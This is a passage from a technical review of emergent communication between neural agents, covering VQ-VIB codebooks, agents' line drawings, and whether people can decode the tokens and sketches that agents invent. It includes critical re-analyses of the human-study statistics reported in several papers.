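where E stands for an average over rounds and the three λs are weights that the researcher sets. U is the utility, meaning success at the task, such as picking the right colour. The second term is the squared error of the decoder's reconstruction, so a small error means high informativeness. Utility and informativeness can differ a great deal. A token that meant only "the lighter of the two" might win every round and still be useless for anything else, whereas the word "blue" helps a listener to find a blue cup or to avoid a blue box.

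The last term replaces the complexity I(x; c), which is hard to calculate directly. It compares the sender's distribution q(z|x) with a standard normal distribution, and is never smaller than the true complexity. For a single coordinate it equals ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²). This is 0 if the mean is 0 and the standard deviation is 1, and if that holds for every colour, the token carries no information about the colour the sender saw. To make colours distinguishable, the network has to shift the means or narrow the spread, either of which increases this term.

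Suppose that four equally common colours lie on a line, with yellow at 0, orange at 1, purple at 4 and blue at 6. Both candidates in the game are different colours, the receiver guesses if they share a token, and the decoder reconstructs the average of the colours that a token covers. The possible codes include these:

| Code | Utility | Squared error | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four tokens | 1.00 | 0 | 2 bits |
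| Yellow and orange share a token | 0.92 | 0.125 | 1.5 bits |
| Yellow and orange share one, purple and blue another | 0.83 | 0.625 | 1 bit |
| One token for everything | 0.50 | 5.69 | 0 bits |

With λ_U = λ_I = 1, and with the true complexity in place of its stand-in, the total for each code is its utility minus its squared error minus λ_C times its complexity:

| λ_C | Four tokens | Three tokens | Two tokens | One token |
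|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.01 | −5.19 |
| 0.8 | −0.60 | −0.41 | −0.59 | −5.19 |
| 2 | −3.00 | −2.21 | −1.79 | −5.19 |
| 6 | −11.00 | −8.21 | −5.79 | −5.19 |

The best code has four tokens when λ_C is 0.2, three when it is 0.8, two when it is 2 and one when it is 6. Yellow and orange merge first because confusing them causes the smallest error.

Tucker and colleagues first trained their agents with little or no complexity penalty and then gradually raised λ_C, so a single training run produced a series of codes from fine to coarse. In a navigation task described in the supplement to *Trading off Utility, Informativeness, and Complexity in Emergent Communication*, agents with 100 codebook vectors (possible tokens) earned more reward than agents with nine at the same complexity, even when nine were enough for that complexity.

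### Comparison with human vocabularies

For the colour game, Tucker and colleagues used the 330 colour chips of the World Color Survey, which recorded how speakers of 110 languages name them. The codebook had 330 vectors, enough to give each chip its own, but the senders used fewer as the penalty rose. *Towards Human-Agent Communication via the Information Bottleneck Principle* (Tucker, Shah and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the work, reports that yellow and orange merged in these agents too, and describes the result as "humanlike lexicon sizes".

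The researchers then matched each human language with the agent code that divided the chips most similarly. The average dissimilarity, where 0 means identical, was 0.16 for VQ-VIB agents and 0.42 for agents trained for utility alone. Part of this gap probably comes from the matching procedure, because the rising penalty produced many codes to choose from, while the agents trained for utility alone all had codes of similar complexity. Agents with one-hot tokens also averaged 0.16 when trained with the same three terms, so the likeness to human naming doesn't depend on giving the tokens positions.

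*Bridging semantics and pragmatics in information-theoretic emergent communication* (Gualdoni, Tucker and colleagues, 2024) made a similar comparison with photographs of everyday objects. About 36 English speakers had named the object in each photograph. The researchers trained 270 pairs of agents with different weights, without showing them any English, and selected the weights whose code aligned best with the English names.

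| Training | Difference from English in vocabulary size | Misalignment with English | Success with trained partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility only | 559 words | 0.84 | 95% |
| Informativeness only | 1,687 words | 0.60 | 83% |
| Best-aligned mixture | 22 words | 0.55 | 72% |

The mixture gave informativeness 98% of the weight, complexity 1.5% and utility 0.5%. The resulting code was very close to English in its number of words, but the words' meanings were only slightly closer to English than those from training for informativeness alone. Agents trained on the mixture were right only 72% of the time in a game where guessing gives 50%, while agents trained for utility alone were right 95% of the time.

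These comparisons measure how similarly two vocabularies divide up the world, regardless of which label goes with which part, so they don't test whether people can understand the codes. One of the agents' codes came closest to Kalam, a language of Papua New Guinea. Even if the match were perfect, a Kalam speaker wouldn't know which colour token 212 stood for. The speaker might learn the code quickly, since every token would correspond to a familiar word, but Tucker and colleagues left experiments with people to future work.

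*Generalization and Translatability in Emergent Communication via Informational Constraints* (2022) paired trained VQ-VIB receivers with simulated English speakers rather than human participants. More complex codes improved performance only up to about the complexity of English. This makes sense because a receiver can't use distinctions that its partner's words don't express.

### When tokens blur instead of merging

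A complexity penalty doesn't always reduce the number of tokens, because a sender can also lower the mutual information by using the same tokens less consistently. Two tokens for two equally common inputs carry 1 bit if the sender never mixes them up, but only about half a bit if it picks the wrong one 11% of the time.

Peng and colleagues ran into this problem with FashionMNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing in ten classes. As they raised the complexity penalty, the original VQ-VIB kept using many tokens. The pictures the decoder made from these tokens became blurrier, because each token could now refer to almost any item. The comparison is a little unfair to the original method, because Tucker and colleagues had added a small extra penalty to favour smaller vocabularies, which Peng and colleagues left out of their main experiments. When Peng and colleagues tried a version of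 it on other images, it helped somewhat but didn't reliably reduce the number of tokens.

Their own variant, VQ-VIB_C, drops the normal distribution. The network turns each picture into a point h, and the program picks token ζ with probability proportional to e^(−‖h − ζ‖²), so nearer tokens are more likely. A penalty on entropy, which measures how widely the choice is spread over tokens, replaces the complexity penalty. This did merge tokens. At first the code had separate tokens for two types of handbag. Later T-shirts, pullovers, coats, shirts and dresses shared a single token, and by the end of training one token covered everything.

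The merged groups follow what the network treats as similar, which may not suit a person. On photographs of living things, one coarse code had only two tokens, which roughly separated plants from animals. On another set of photographs, the researchers wanted 20 categories, including two different sorts of vehicles. Accuracy on these categories fell steadily as the code became coarser, so merging did not help there.

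### Choosing a level of detail by eye

Peng and colleagues wanted people to choose how detailed a network's code should be for a new task. The choice matters most when labelled examples are scarce. With one example each of tops, shoes and other items, VQ-VIB_C classified about 70% of pictures correctly at an intermediate level of detail, and did worse with finer or coarser codes. With 50 examples of each, the most detailed codes did nearly as well as the best.

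For the human test, the researchers recruited 80 native English speakers through Prolific, a website for paid studies, and split them into four groups of 20. Each person saw four versions of a network, saved near the start of training, at the point of lowest reconstruction error, at an intermediate error and at the end. Two groups saw pictures of the tokens as the decoder reconstructed them, one group for VQ-VIB_C and the other for the original VQ-VIB. The remaining two groups saw only a plot of the reconstruction error for one of the two methods.

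Participants answered three questions, in random order, about which version best suited a given way of sorting the clothes. One question sorted them into tops, shoes and other items, and the right answwas the intermediate version. Another sorted them into all ten classes, and the right answer was the most detailed version. The third used three odd groups, one of which combined pullovers, dresses and sneakers. The most detailed version was right here too, because the odd groups separate items that look alike. Guessing would be right 25% of the time on each question.

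| What participants saw | Tops, shoes, other | Ten classes | Odd groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| VQ-VIB_C, token pictures | 55% | 75% | 90% |
| VQ-VIB_C, error plot | 10% | 70% | 85% |
| Original VQ-VIB, token pictures | 10% | 90% | 90% |
| Original VQ-VIB, error plot | 10% | 80% | 85% |

Only the first question is informative, because people could answer the other two by always choosing the most detailed version. With the VQ-VIB_C pictures, 11 of 20 people answered the first question correctly, compared with 2 of 20 who saw the corresponding error plot (p < 0.01).

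The 45-point difference, however, exaggerates how much the pictures helped. The three weaker groups combined were right 6 times out of 60, when guessing would have given about 15, so something drew them to a wrong answer. Those who saw the error plots often chose the version with the lowest error, which is natural if nothing else distinguishes the options. Accuracy with the VQ-VIB_C pictures was 30 points above guessing, or 0.40 after correcting for chance.

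The 55% is also imprecise because it comes from only 20 people, and its 95% confidence interval is about 34% to 74%. Peng and colleagues report a standard error of 6 points, but 11 correct answers out of 20 give a standard error of 11 points. They seem to have used the variance instead of the standard deviation. The result is still clearly better than guessing.

The instructions told participants to look for versions that could represent all the required categories and, among those, to prefer the one with the fewest tokens. They also included two worked examples with the answers explained. So the study tested whether people could apply this rule to pictures of tokens, not whether they could work out for themselves what makes a good level of detail.

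At least some of them did apply it. Someone who always chose the most detailed version would have failed the question about tops and shoes, and someone who only looked for slightly more than three tokens would have failed the one about odd groups. In the group with VQ-VIB_C pictures, 11 of the 20 people got the first question right and 18 got the second, so at least nine got both. Those nine must have paid attention to what the tokens represented, unless they were lucky.

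It is unclear whether people would choose better than a computer. Peng and colleagues also had a program test each version on a few labelled examples and keep the best. With two examples of each group, one of them set aside for this test, the selected networks averaged 73% accuracy, while the right level of detail gave more than 80%, so a person might do better than the program. But 45% of the people with the best pictures chose wrongly, and the researchers didn't report how accurate the networks would have been with the versions people picked.

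### From choosing a code to decoding a message

Participants in this study saw the whole vocabulary at once and judged how finely it divided the clothes. They did not have to decode messages, which would have meant seeing one token and picking the item that the sender meant. A person can recognize that a code has separate tokens for shirts, shoes and bags without knowing which token stands for which category.

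The decoder had also already done the hardest part, turning each token into a picture. People who received a token with its picture might decode it easily, at least when the picture was clear. If they received only the token's number, they would have to guess. The experiment therefore provides some evidence that people can interpret a machine's code when its tokens come with pictures, but no evidence that they can do so without them.

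A coarser code also limits how accurately anyone can decode it. Suppose T-shirts, pullovers, coats, shirts and dresses share one token, and each of the other five classes has its own. Someone who knows this code perfectly still has to guess when choosing between two classes that share the token, which make up 10 of the 45 possible pairs. The best possible accuracy is then 89%. It drops to 60% if they have to choose among all ten classes. These errors don't matter to someone who only needs to know whether an item is a shoe.

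No published experiment from 2024 to 2026 appears to have asked people to decode tokens from VQ-VIB or a similar codebook. Researchers have studied such codes in other ways, as in *CtD* (2026), which builds messages from several codebook vectors and concentrates on measuring compositionality. Eaton, Balloch and colleagues (2024), in *The Interpretability of Codebooks in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning is Limited*, studied codebooks inside a single agent learning to predict a game world. They found that the codes were inconsistent, were not guaranteed to be unique and did little to separate one concept from another. Those codes were not messages to a partner, so the finding may not carry over to VQ-VIB, but it is a reason to doubt that a short list of tokens will be readable just because it is short.

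## Recognizing what agents have drawn

In the clothing study, people saw pictures that a decoder had made from the tokens. Agents can also send a picture as the message itself. People can recognize a drawing of a horse without learning a code, because they already know what horses look like. But when two networks draw only for each other, this resemblance doesn't help them, as long as the receiver can tell the drawings apart.

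### From a photograph to twenty lines

Mihai and Hare (2021), in *Learning to Draw*, trained a sender and a receiver to play the referential game with line drawings. The photographs came from STL-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes of animals and vehicles. A round goes like this:

1. The sender receives the target photograph but not the distractors. VGG16, an existing network that had learned to name objects in photographs, processes the picture, and another layer compresses the result to 64 numbers.
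2. A small network turns these into 80 numbers, the coordinates of both ends of 20 straight lines.
3. A renderer draws the lines in black on a white canvas.
4. The receiver gets the drawing and the candidate photographs. It turns each of them into 64 numbers, again using VGG16 and some further layers.
5. The receiver multiplies the drawing's numbers by those of each photograph, pair by pair, and adds up the products. It picks the photograph with the highest total.

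The renderer gives every pixel a brightness between 0 (black) and 1 (white):

brightness = Π [1 − exp(−dᵢ² / σ²)]

Here dᵢ is the distance from the pixel to line i, σ² is 0.0005 on a canvas 2 units wide, and the product runs over all 20 lines. With a single line, a pixel on the line is black, a pixel one step away is grey (0.58), and a pixel two steps away is almost white (0.97). Because of these soft edges, moving the end of a line a little changes the greys a little, so the program can calculate how each of the 80 numbers should change to help the receiver.

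### The game loss and the perceptual loss

Training tries to make a number called the loss as small as possible. For the game, Mihai and Hare used

game loss = Σ max(0, 1 − x_target + xⱼ)

where x_target is the target's score, xⱼ is the score of distractor j, and the sum runs over all distractors. Suppose the target scores 5.0 and two distractors score 4.6 and 3.2. The receiver picks the right photograph, but the first distractor still adds 0.6 to the loss because the target beats it by less than 1. What the drawing looks like doesn't enter into the formula at all.

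The perceptual loss adds a penalty for drawings that differ from the sender's photograph, as VGG16 processes them. At each of five depths, the network produces a feature map, a grid in which every position has a list of numbers for the visual patterns present there. The early maps mostly register edges and small details, and the later ones register larger shapes. The loss compares the maps for the drawing, S, with those for the photograph, P:

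perceptual loss = Σ_l (w_l / H_l W_l) Σ ‖Ŝ_l − P̂_l‖²

The inner sum runs over all positions in map l, which is H_l positions high and W_l wide and has weight w_l. The hats show that each list has first been scaled to length 1. The squared difference at a position is then 2 − 2cos θ, where θ is the angle between the two lists. This difference is 0 if the drawing and the photograph have the same mix of patterns there, and 2 if they have none in common.

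When Mihai and Hare used only the first or second map, the drawings were unrecognizable. With the third, fourth and fifth maps, the drawings became increasingly structured. So a drawing has to match the photograph's larger shapes, because matching the fine detail alone does little to help people recognize it.

Another experiment used photographs of celebrities in the game but replaced the photograph in this comparison with one fixed picture of a dog. The agents could still communicate with drawings that all looked like dogs, though less successfully. The receiver presumably used small differences between the dogs to choose the right face. A person might recognize every drawing as a dog without being able to tell which celebrity it stood for.

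### What six people recognized

For the human test, Mihai and Hare recruited two groups of six people aged 20 to 35. Each person played 150 games on a web page, 30 with each of five trained senders, and had as much time as they wanted. The agents had trained on the standard game with 99 distractors, which would be very hard for people, so the test used nine. One group received no feedback, and its results were:

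| Game and training | Lines | Trained receiver | People, exact photograph | People, right class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, game loss only | 20 | 100% | 8.3% | 15.0% |
| Standard, both losses | 20 | 93.3% | 38.3% | 55.6% |
| Standard, both losses | 50 | 100% | 37.2% | 47.8% |
| Object-class, both losses | 20 | 83.3% | 23.9% | 23.9% |
| Object-class, both losses | 50 | 90.0% | 38.9% | 38.9% |

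When the agents were trained with the game loss alone, people were right in 15 of 180 games, and guessing would give about 18. The trained receiver got all 30 of the same drawings right. Adding the perceptual loss raised people's accuracy to 38.3%, a difference far too large to be explained by which people took part. The trained receiver's accuracy fell from 100% to 93.3%, but that is a difference of two games out of 30, so the pilot is weak evidence on whether the perceptual loss makes communication between agents worse.

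Mihai and Hare conclude that people are better at recognizing the class of a drawing than the exact photograph, even for drawings made with the game loss alone. But anyone who picks the right photograph also picks the right class, so the class score can never be lower than the photograph score. In the standard game, each distractor has a one in ten chance of sharing the target's class, so a random guess picks the right class 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 19% of the time, compared with 10% for the right photograph. The class score of 15.0% for the game loss alone is therefore no evidence that people recognized anything, and the class score of 55.6% becomes about 0.45 after correcting for chance.

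This also lets us estimate how much of the 38.3% came from recognizing the class. Someone who always knew the class but had to guess among its photographs would find the exact target about 65% of the time. People chose the right class 55.6% of the time, which is what they would score if they knew it in about 45% of games and guessed blindly in the rest. They would then pick the exact photograph 0.45 × 65% + 0.55 × 10%, or about 35% of the time, which differs from the actual 38.3% by well within the sampling error. With these drawings, people may have recognized "a ship" or "a horse" fairly often and learned almost nothing about which ship or horse it was. The trained receiver was right 28 times out of 30, so it must have used more than the class.

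### Drawing a class instead of a photograph

In the object-class game, every candidate belongs to a different class, so recognizing the class is enough to win. Mihai and Hare hoped this would lead the sender to draw the general idea of a ship instead of the details of one ship. In one version, the sender saw a different photograph from the one the receiver had to find, though both showed the same class. The drawings became more uniform, and the researchers describe them as more like symbols for a whole class.

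People found these drawings harder to recognize, at least with 20 lines. They picked the right class 23.9% of the time, a corrected score of 0.15, compared with 0.45 for drawings from the standard game. A sender that uses one fixed drawing for all ships has less need to make it look like any of them, because the receiver can learn what it stands for. The perceptual loss encourages resemblance, but evidently not always enough to make the drawings recognizable.

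With 50 lines, accuracy in the object-class game rose to 38.9%. More lines made no such difference in the standard game. But each row of the table comes from a single trained sender, and all five senders began from the same random seed. In another experiment, Mihai and Hare overlaid drawings by ten separately trained senders. The drawings showed the same key features of a picture but varied in the details, so retraining could change the human scores.

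The details that help people do not necessarily help the agents much. With 100 candidates to choose from, agents succeeded 71% of the time when they drew 30 lines and 69% when they drew 50. When Mihai and Hare had them draw dots instead, they succeeded 75% of the time with ten dots, though the drawings meant nothing to a human viewer. With a hundred dots, success fell to 66%, but outlines of objects began to appear. If agents were trained only to succeed at the game, nothing would push them from ten dots to a hundred.

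### Feedback on each guess

The second group of six people played the same games, but after each guess they learned whether it was right and saw the correct photograph.

| Game and training | Lines | No feedback | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, game loss only | 20 | 8.3% | 13.9% |
| Standard, both losses | 20 | 38.3% | 37.8% |
| Standard, both losses | 50 | 37.2% | 42.8% |
| Object-class, both losses | 20 | 23.9% | 32.2% |
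| Object-class, both losses | 50 | 38.9% | 41.7% |

Mihai and Hare found a significant improvement only for the drawings made with the game loss alone, and they report a p-value below 0.0001 for it. This is very hard to reconcile with their numbers. The averages come with spreads of 5.4 points without feedback and 3.0 points with it. If these are standard deviations across the six people in each group, Welch's t-test, which allows the groups to have different spreads, gives

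t = (13.9 − 8.3) / √(5.4²/6 + 3.0²/6) ≈ 2.2

with about 8 degrees of freedom, and p is about 0.06. If the spreads are standard errors instead, p is about 0.4. The raw counts lead to a similar conclusion. The two groups were right 25 and 15 times out of 180, and even if all the answers were independent, p would be about 0.09.

The group with feedback was not clearly above the 10% chance level either. Most participants spent one to two and a half minutes on each of these drawings, so lack of effort is an unlikely explanation. Mihai and Hare suggest that thirty games may be too few to learn a sender's habits.

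In the other four settings combined, people were right 34.6% of the time without feedback and 38.6% with it. Feedback may well help a little, but groups of six are too small to show a gain of that size.

### A vision network trained on captions

People can do better than 38.3% at recognizing drawings made of 20 straight lines. In a follow-up, *Shared Visual Representations of Drawing for Communication*, Mihai and Hare (2021) replaced VGG16 with the image network of CLIP, a model that had learned to match images with written descriptions. They also tried a second way of encouraging drawings to resemble the photograph, borrowed from a drawing method called CLIPDraw. It makes four copies of the drawing, each tilted, resized and cropped at random, and rewards the sender if the vision network's final output for every copy is close to its output for the photograph. Without the distortions, this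 reward does not produce drawings that look like the photograph, probably because an odd pattern of lines can yield the right output when the network is given it in one exact position.

People again chose among ten photographs. The researchers also tested whether CLIP could identify a drawing's class, by checking which of several short texts, such as "a drawing of a" followed by a class name, best matched the drawing.

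| Vision network | Added loss | People, exact photograph | People, right class | CLIP, right class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | none | 8.3% | 15.0% | 7.3% |
| VGG16 | perceptual | 38.3% | 55.6% | 24.0% |
| VGG16 | CLIPDraw-style | 34% | 49.3% | 41.2% |
| CLIP | none | 5.6% | 15.6% | 9.4% |
| CLIP | perceptual | 45.3% | 63.3% | 96.4% |
| CLIP | CLIPDraw-style | 62.7% | 83.3% | 96.6% |

With the best combination, people were right 62.7% of the time, a corrected score of 0.59, while the trained receiver was right 96.7% of the time. The human figure is imprecise. The paper describes six participants, but 45.3% and 62.7% correspond to whole numbers of correct answers only if five people played 30 games each.

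Recognition improved when a better vision network was combined with a penalty for drawings that the network represents differently from the photograph. With the better network and the game loss alone, people remained at chance. Mihai and Hare compare these drawings to hash codes, strings of characters that identify a computer file without describing its contents.

These networks had also learned from people, VGG16 from photographs they had labelled and CLIP from text they had written. The agents saw no human sketches during the game, but the standard of likeness that made their drawings readable came largely from human descriptions of images. Mihai and Hare raised this issue in their first paper and proposed repeating the experiment with a vision network trained without labels.

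### Whether a model can stand in for human judges

Testing drawings on CLIP is much cheaper than testing them on people, and the last column of the table covers 8,000 games for each sender, but CLIP's scores are a poor guide to the human results. With VGG16 drawings, CLIP identified the class 41% of the time when they were made with the CLIPDraw-style loss and 24% when they were made with the perceptual loss, while people did slightly worse with the CLIPDraw-style loss. CLIP scored almost the same on the two kinds of drawing made with its own network, but people's scores differed by 20 points. Mihai and Hare warn of a bias here, because CLIP helped to make these drawings and then classified them.

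Lei, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent Communication in Interactive Sketch Question Answering*, used both a model and people. The sender sees a photograph and draws it without knowing the receiver's question about it, such as what the people in the background are doing. The receiver can mark the parts of the drawing that seem relevant, and the sender adds detail there before the receiver answers. The drawings are made of pixels rather than a fixed set of lines, and a limit on the number of dark pixels controls their detail.

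Lei and colleagues routinely measure human interpretability without people, using a distance between CLIP's outputs for different pictures. To check this measure, they had 12 people rate drawings from three senders on a scale from 0 (fully understandable) to 1 (not understandable).

| How the sender learned | CLIP distance | Human rating |
|---|---|---|
| To help answer questions | 0.91 | 0.998 |
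| Both aims combined | 0.18 | 0.600 |
| To draw recognizably | 0.12 | 0.478 |

Both measures rank the senders in the same order. Lei and colleagues take this as evidence that the measures are consistent, and describe the drawings of the last two senders as interpretable. But the human rating for the combined sender falls in the "not understandable" half of the scale, while its CLIP distance is close to the best of the three. Someone who saw only the CLIP distances would expect people to report much less trouble understanding these drawings than they did.

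Ten people then took the receiver's place and answered 300 questions from the drawings. They got 66% of yes-or-no questions right, compared with 70% for the trained receiver, and 29% of open questions, compared with 38%. On questions about numbers, they beat the receiver, 40% to 26%. People never did this well against the receiver in the photograph game. Part of their success comes from the questions, since guessing would get half of the yes-or-no questions right, and common sense suggests likely answers to many others, such as how many wheels a bicycle has. A group that answered without any drawing would show how much the drawings added.

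### Drawings that turn into conventions

A drawing can start out recognizable and lose its likeness as the partners get used to it. In *Emergent Graphical Conventions in a Visual Communication Game*, Qiu, Xie and colleagues (2021) describe how two people might do this with a rooster, first drawing the whole bird and eventually just its comb. To simulate this, they started with a sender that could already draw recognizable sketches. It drew five strokes at a time, and after each batch the receiver could choose a picture or wait for more. The reward for a correct choice shrank by 15% with every extra batch, up to a maximum of seven, which favored shorter drawings.

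After training, the agents were right 98% of the time on familiar pictures and nearly always needed only the first five strokes. Their rabbit drawings had come to emphasize the long ears, and their giraffe drawings the neck. Every horse had three vertical lines, and every pig had a single line on the right. A person might recognize the ears but would be unlikely to read one line as a pig without having seen earlier drawings.

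Qiu and colleagues did not test this with people. They defined three properties of the drawings and measured all of them with models:

- Iconicity, or likeness to the subject, is the trained receiver's accuracy on new pictures. For categories that had not come up in training, it was 39%, compared with 48% when the original sketches stayed unsimplified. The paper puts chance at 25%, although a receiver that has to pick one of three pictures would be right a third of the time by guessing.
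- Symbolicity, or how consistently the drawings differ between categories, is the accuracy of a VGG16 network that has seen labelled examples of them. It was higher for the simplified drawings than for the original photographs.
- Semanticity, or whether related things have similar drawings, is a correlation with distances between the category names in a language model. It was 0.43 for the simplified drawings and 0.55 for the original sketches.

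High symbolicity suggests that a newcomer could learn the drawings from examples, because each category has its own reliable mark. The newcomer might still not recognize them at first sight. The single line for a pig scores very high on symbolicity because it is the same every time.

The agents did draw more for unfamiliar subjects, averaging about one batch of strokes for familiar pictures, 2.4 for new pictures of familiar categories and 3.8 for new categories. Qiu and colleagues interpret this as a return to more lifelike drawing when no convention is available. Adding strokes might help in a game with a person, who could wait until the drawing was clear. But the sender starts with the strokes its partner has learned to find most distinctive, and nobody has tested whether the later ones would make the drawing clear to a person.

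### Drawing for many partners

If a long partnership makes drawings more private, practising with many partners might keep them readable. *Contrastive Multimodal Learning for Emergence of Graphical Sensory-Motor Communication* (2022) studied whether a population of agents could agree on a set of drawn signs. In *Drawing with Strangers*, Kim (2026) tested whether agents could read drawings from a population they had never met.

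Kim trained 16 separate groups of agents, in which every agent drew for every other. Each drawing had 20 straight strokes, as in Mihai and Hare's game, and the receiver chose among ten pictures, one from each class. The sender and receiver saw different pictures of the target's class. Kim stopped training each group when its members understood each other at a fixed level, so that large groups would not do better just because they had practised to a higher standard. A sender from one group then drew for a receiver from another.

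| Pictures | Agents per group | Accuracy within the group | Accuracy between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 1 | 95% | 22.9% |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 256 | 95% | 89.8% |
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 1 | 60% | 15.7% |
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 64 | 60% | 46.0% |

Even an agent that had practised only with itself could make drawings that a stranger interpreted slightly better than chance. That would not happen with arbitrary numbered symbols. With 256 agents per group, strangers understood drawings of digits almost as well as group members did.

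Making the networks four to five times larger had no such effect, so the improvement did not come from more capacity. Accuracy between groups rose much more slowly when only one side varied, with many senders trained with a single receiver or one sender with many receivers. In these cases, all the agents on one side could still adapt to the one agent they shared.

Kim attributes the result to how closely the drawings resemble the pictures. For comparison, he trained senders without a receiver, using a perceptual loss that taught them only to draw a likeness. Larger groups produced drawings closer to these senders' drawings, and agents whose drawings were closer also communicated better with strangers (absolute correlations of 0.50 to 0.74). However, the correlations combine agents from groups of all sizes, so anything else that changes with group size could contribute to them.

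The "strangers" in the title all had the same network design and practised on the same collection of pictures, so they could converge on features that such networks detect easily and people barely notice. Kim reports no test with human participants, and describes even the drawings from the largest groups as highly abstract to the human eye. He expects that producing drawings people can read will take more than larger populations.

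A person could easily take the unfamiliar receiver's place, since the game already has ten candidates from ten classes, like Mihai and Hare's object-class game. If people's accuracy rose with group size as the agents' did, practice with many partners would be a way to make drawings readable to people without rewarding likeness directly. If it stayed near the 10% expected by chance, the groups would have found a code that these networks share but people can't read.

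## Whether a correct guess shows a shared concept

A message may not mean the same thing to a person as it does to the trained receiver, even when the person picks the right picture. Someone who understands very little of a message can still win many two-picture games, and a person and a network can both be right for different reasons.

### What one distinction is worth

Suppose that a share p of the items in a game are living things, that the program draws both candidates at random, and that a person can tell from the message only whether the target is alive. One candidate is living and the other is not with probability 2p(1 − p), and the person then always wins. In all other rounds both candidates fit the message, so the person guesses and wins half the time. The expected accuracy is

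2p(1 − p) + ½[1 − 2p(1 − p)] = ½ + p(1 − p)

Accuracy is highest, at 75%, when half of the items are alive, and is still 71% when 30% are. A person could reach 68%, the score in the survey with English words, using a distinction that sets only 24% of the items apart from the rest, or using an even split that they misread 14% of the time.

The survey participants probably understood more than this, since "dolphin" means more to an English speaker than "animal", but the score alone can't show it. The 70% average in the token-map test isn't evidence that participants understood more than one distinction either, since they could score 100% just by telling animals from vehicles.

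The calculation extends to messages that identify one of K equally common kinds. A person who knows the kind picks at random among the candidates that belong to it. With d candidates, the expected accuracy is (K/d)[1 − (1 − 1/K)^d]:

| Kinds the person can tell apart | 2 candidates | 10 candidates | 128 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 20% | 1.6% |
| 10 | 95% | 65% | 7.8% |
| 50 | 99% | 91% | 36% |
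| 1,000 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | 94% |

A high score with 128 candidates is much stronger evidence of a detailed shared vocabulary than a high score with two. Even then, the proof by Ben Zion and colleagues implies that the kinds this vocabulary distinguishes need not be ones people would recognize.

### How two symbols can win 99% of games

Four of the senders that Lazaridou and colleagues trained won 99% of their games using only two symbols. If each symbol stood for a fixed group of objects, a sender with two symbols could win only about 75% of games, and reaching 99% would take about 50 groups.

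But these senders saw both pictures, and comparing the two takes only two symbols. Let f be any property that both networks can measure in a picture. The sender chooses symbol 1 if the target has more of f than the distractor, and symbol 2 if it has less. The receiver picks the picture with more of f when it gets symbol 1, and the one with less when it gets symbol 2. They win every round in which the pictures differ in f, however many kinds of object there are.

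For example, suppose that f is 0.9 for a dog, 0.7 for a cat, 0.4 for a car and 0.1 for a spoon. A person has learned that symbol 1 means "living" and symbol 2 means "not living":

| Target | Distractor | Symbol | Trained receiver | Person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | Spoon | 1 | Right | Right |
| Car | Dog | 2 | Right | Right |
| Dog | Cat | 1 | Right | Guesses |
| Cat | Dog | 2 | Right | Guesses |
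| Car | Spoon | 1 | Right | Guesses |

The sender gives the cat symbol 1 when it appears next to a spoon and symbol 2 when it appears next to a dog, so neither symbol means "cat" or "living". But a tally of the symbol the sender used most often for each object would still roughly separate living from non-living things, because the living things here have more of f. Lazaridou and colleagues used this kind of tally, which may be why they saw the two symbols as a noisy version of that division.

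With equal numbers of living and non-living things, the person in the example would win at most 75% of games. If living things had more of f than non-living ones in only 80% of mixed pairs, the person would win 65% of games (½ × 0.80 + ½ × 0.50), while the agents would still win nearly all of them.

Nobody has shown that the two-symbol senders followed exactly this rule. But they must have made some comparison, and it did not depend entirely on the details of one photograph. In another version of the game, the sender and receiver saw different photographs of the same kinds of object, such as a Chihuahua and a Boston terrier. One sender won 92% of these games with two symbols. Another won 98% with three symbols, although three fixed groups would allow at most 83%.

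People can use comparisons, as when they ask for "the bigger one". Whether they could learn a code like this depends on whether they can see f.

### Winning with random numbers

In *How agents see things*, Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018) examined what such agents pick up from the pictures. They repeated Lazaridou and colleagues' games with 100 sets of random starting weights, using the sender design that had learned larger vocabularies.

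The researchers compared three representations of the same photographs: the 4,096 numbers the agents received as input, the sender's internal numbers and the receiver's internal numbers. For each representation, they calculated how similar every photograph was to every other, then correlated the three lists of similarities. A correlation of 1 means two representations rank all pairs of photographs in the same order of similarity.

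When the agents learned to communicate, they came to represent the pictures in almost the same way as each other, but less like the original input. In the 96 runs where this happened, the sender's and receiver's representations had a correlation of 0.98 with each other but only 0.33 with the input. In the four runs that failed, the correlation between the agents was only 0.39, and their representations stayed closer to the input (0.58 for the sender and 0.42 for the receiver).

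Photographs of the same object became less alike in the agents' representations, with average similarity falling from 1.94 to 0.57 on a standardized scale. In the sender's representation, two photographs of avocados went from 0.82 to −0.27, while a cabin in a field and a telephone went from 0.02 to 0.94. This is evidence against the harmless explanation that the agents simply stopped representing the differences between dogs because they never had to tell one dog from another. That should have made photographs of the same object more alike.

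Bouchacourt and Baroni then replaced the input with random numbers, so that there was no object to communicate about. Guessing would win 50% of these games:

| Photographs in training | Test: same photographs for both agents | Test: different photographs | Test: random numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same for both agents | 100% | 72% | 95% |
| Different for each agent | 98% | 83% | 87% |

They also took 1,000 pairs of random inputs and made each member of a pair the target in turn. The sender's preferred symbol changed in more than 99% of the pairs. With a code of 100 fixed categories, the symbol would change in at most 99% of pairs, and only if the code used all 100 symbols equally often, so the sender was very probably comparing the two inputs. A more direct test would keep the target and change the distractor, since a fixed code would then keep the same symbol.

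The result with random numbers does not quite establish Bouchacourt and Baroni's suggestion that the agents had extracted no concept-level information in training. A network that scored every input for its resemblance to an animal would also score random numbers, and two networks with the same scoring method would give them the same scores. Similarly, people who have the concept of a dog might agree on which of two ink blots looks more like one. The 72% in the table also shows that agents trained on identical photographs had learned something that carried over to other photographs of the same objects.

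But the experiment does show that an agent can score almost perfectly with a partner using a code that works even when the images contain no objects. If a person and the trained receiver both pick a photograph of a dolphin, the person is presumably relying on the dolphin, while the receiver may be relying on a numerical pattern that would have worked just as well without one.

### Changing the game so that noise no longer works

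Dessì, Kharitonov and Baroni (2021), in *Interpretable agent communication from scratch*, tried to prevent such codes by changing the game. The sender saw only the target, so it could not compare the target with the distractors, and the receiver had to find the target among 128 photographs. The agents could use 2,048 symbols and learned to process images from scratch, without a vision network already trained to name objects.

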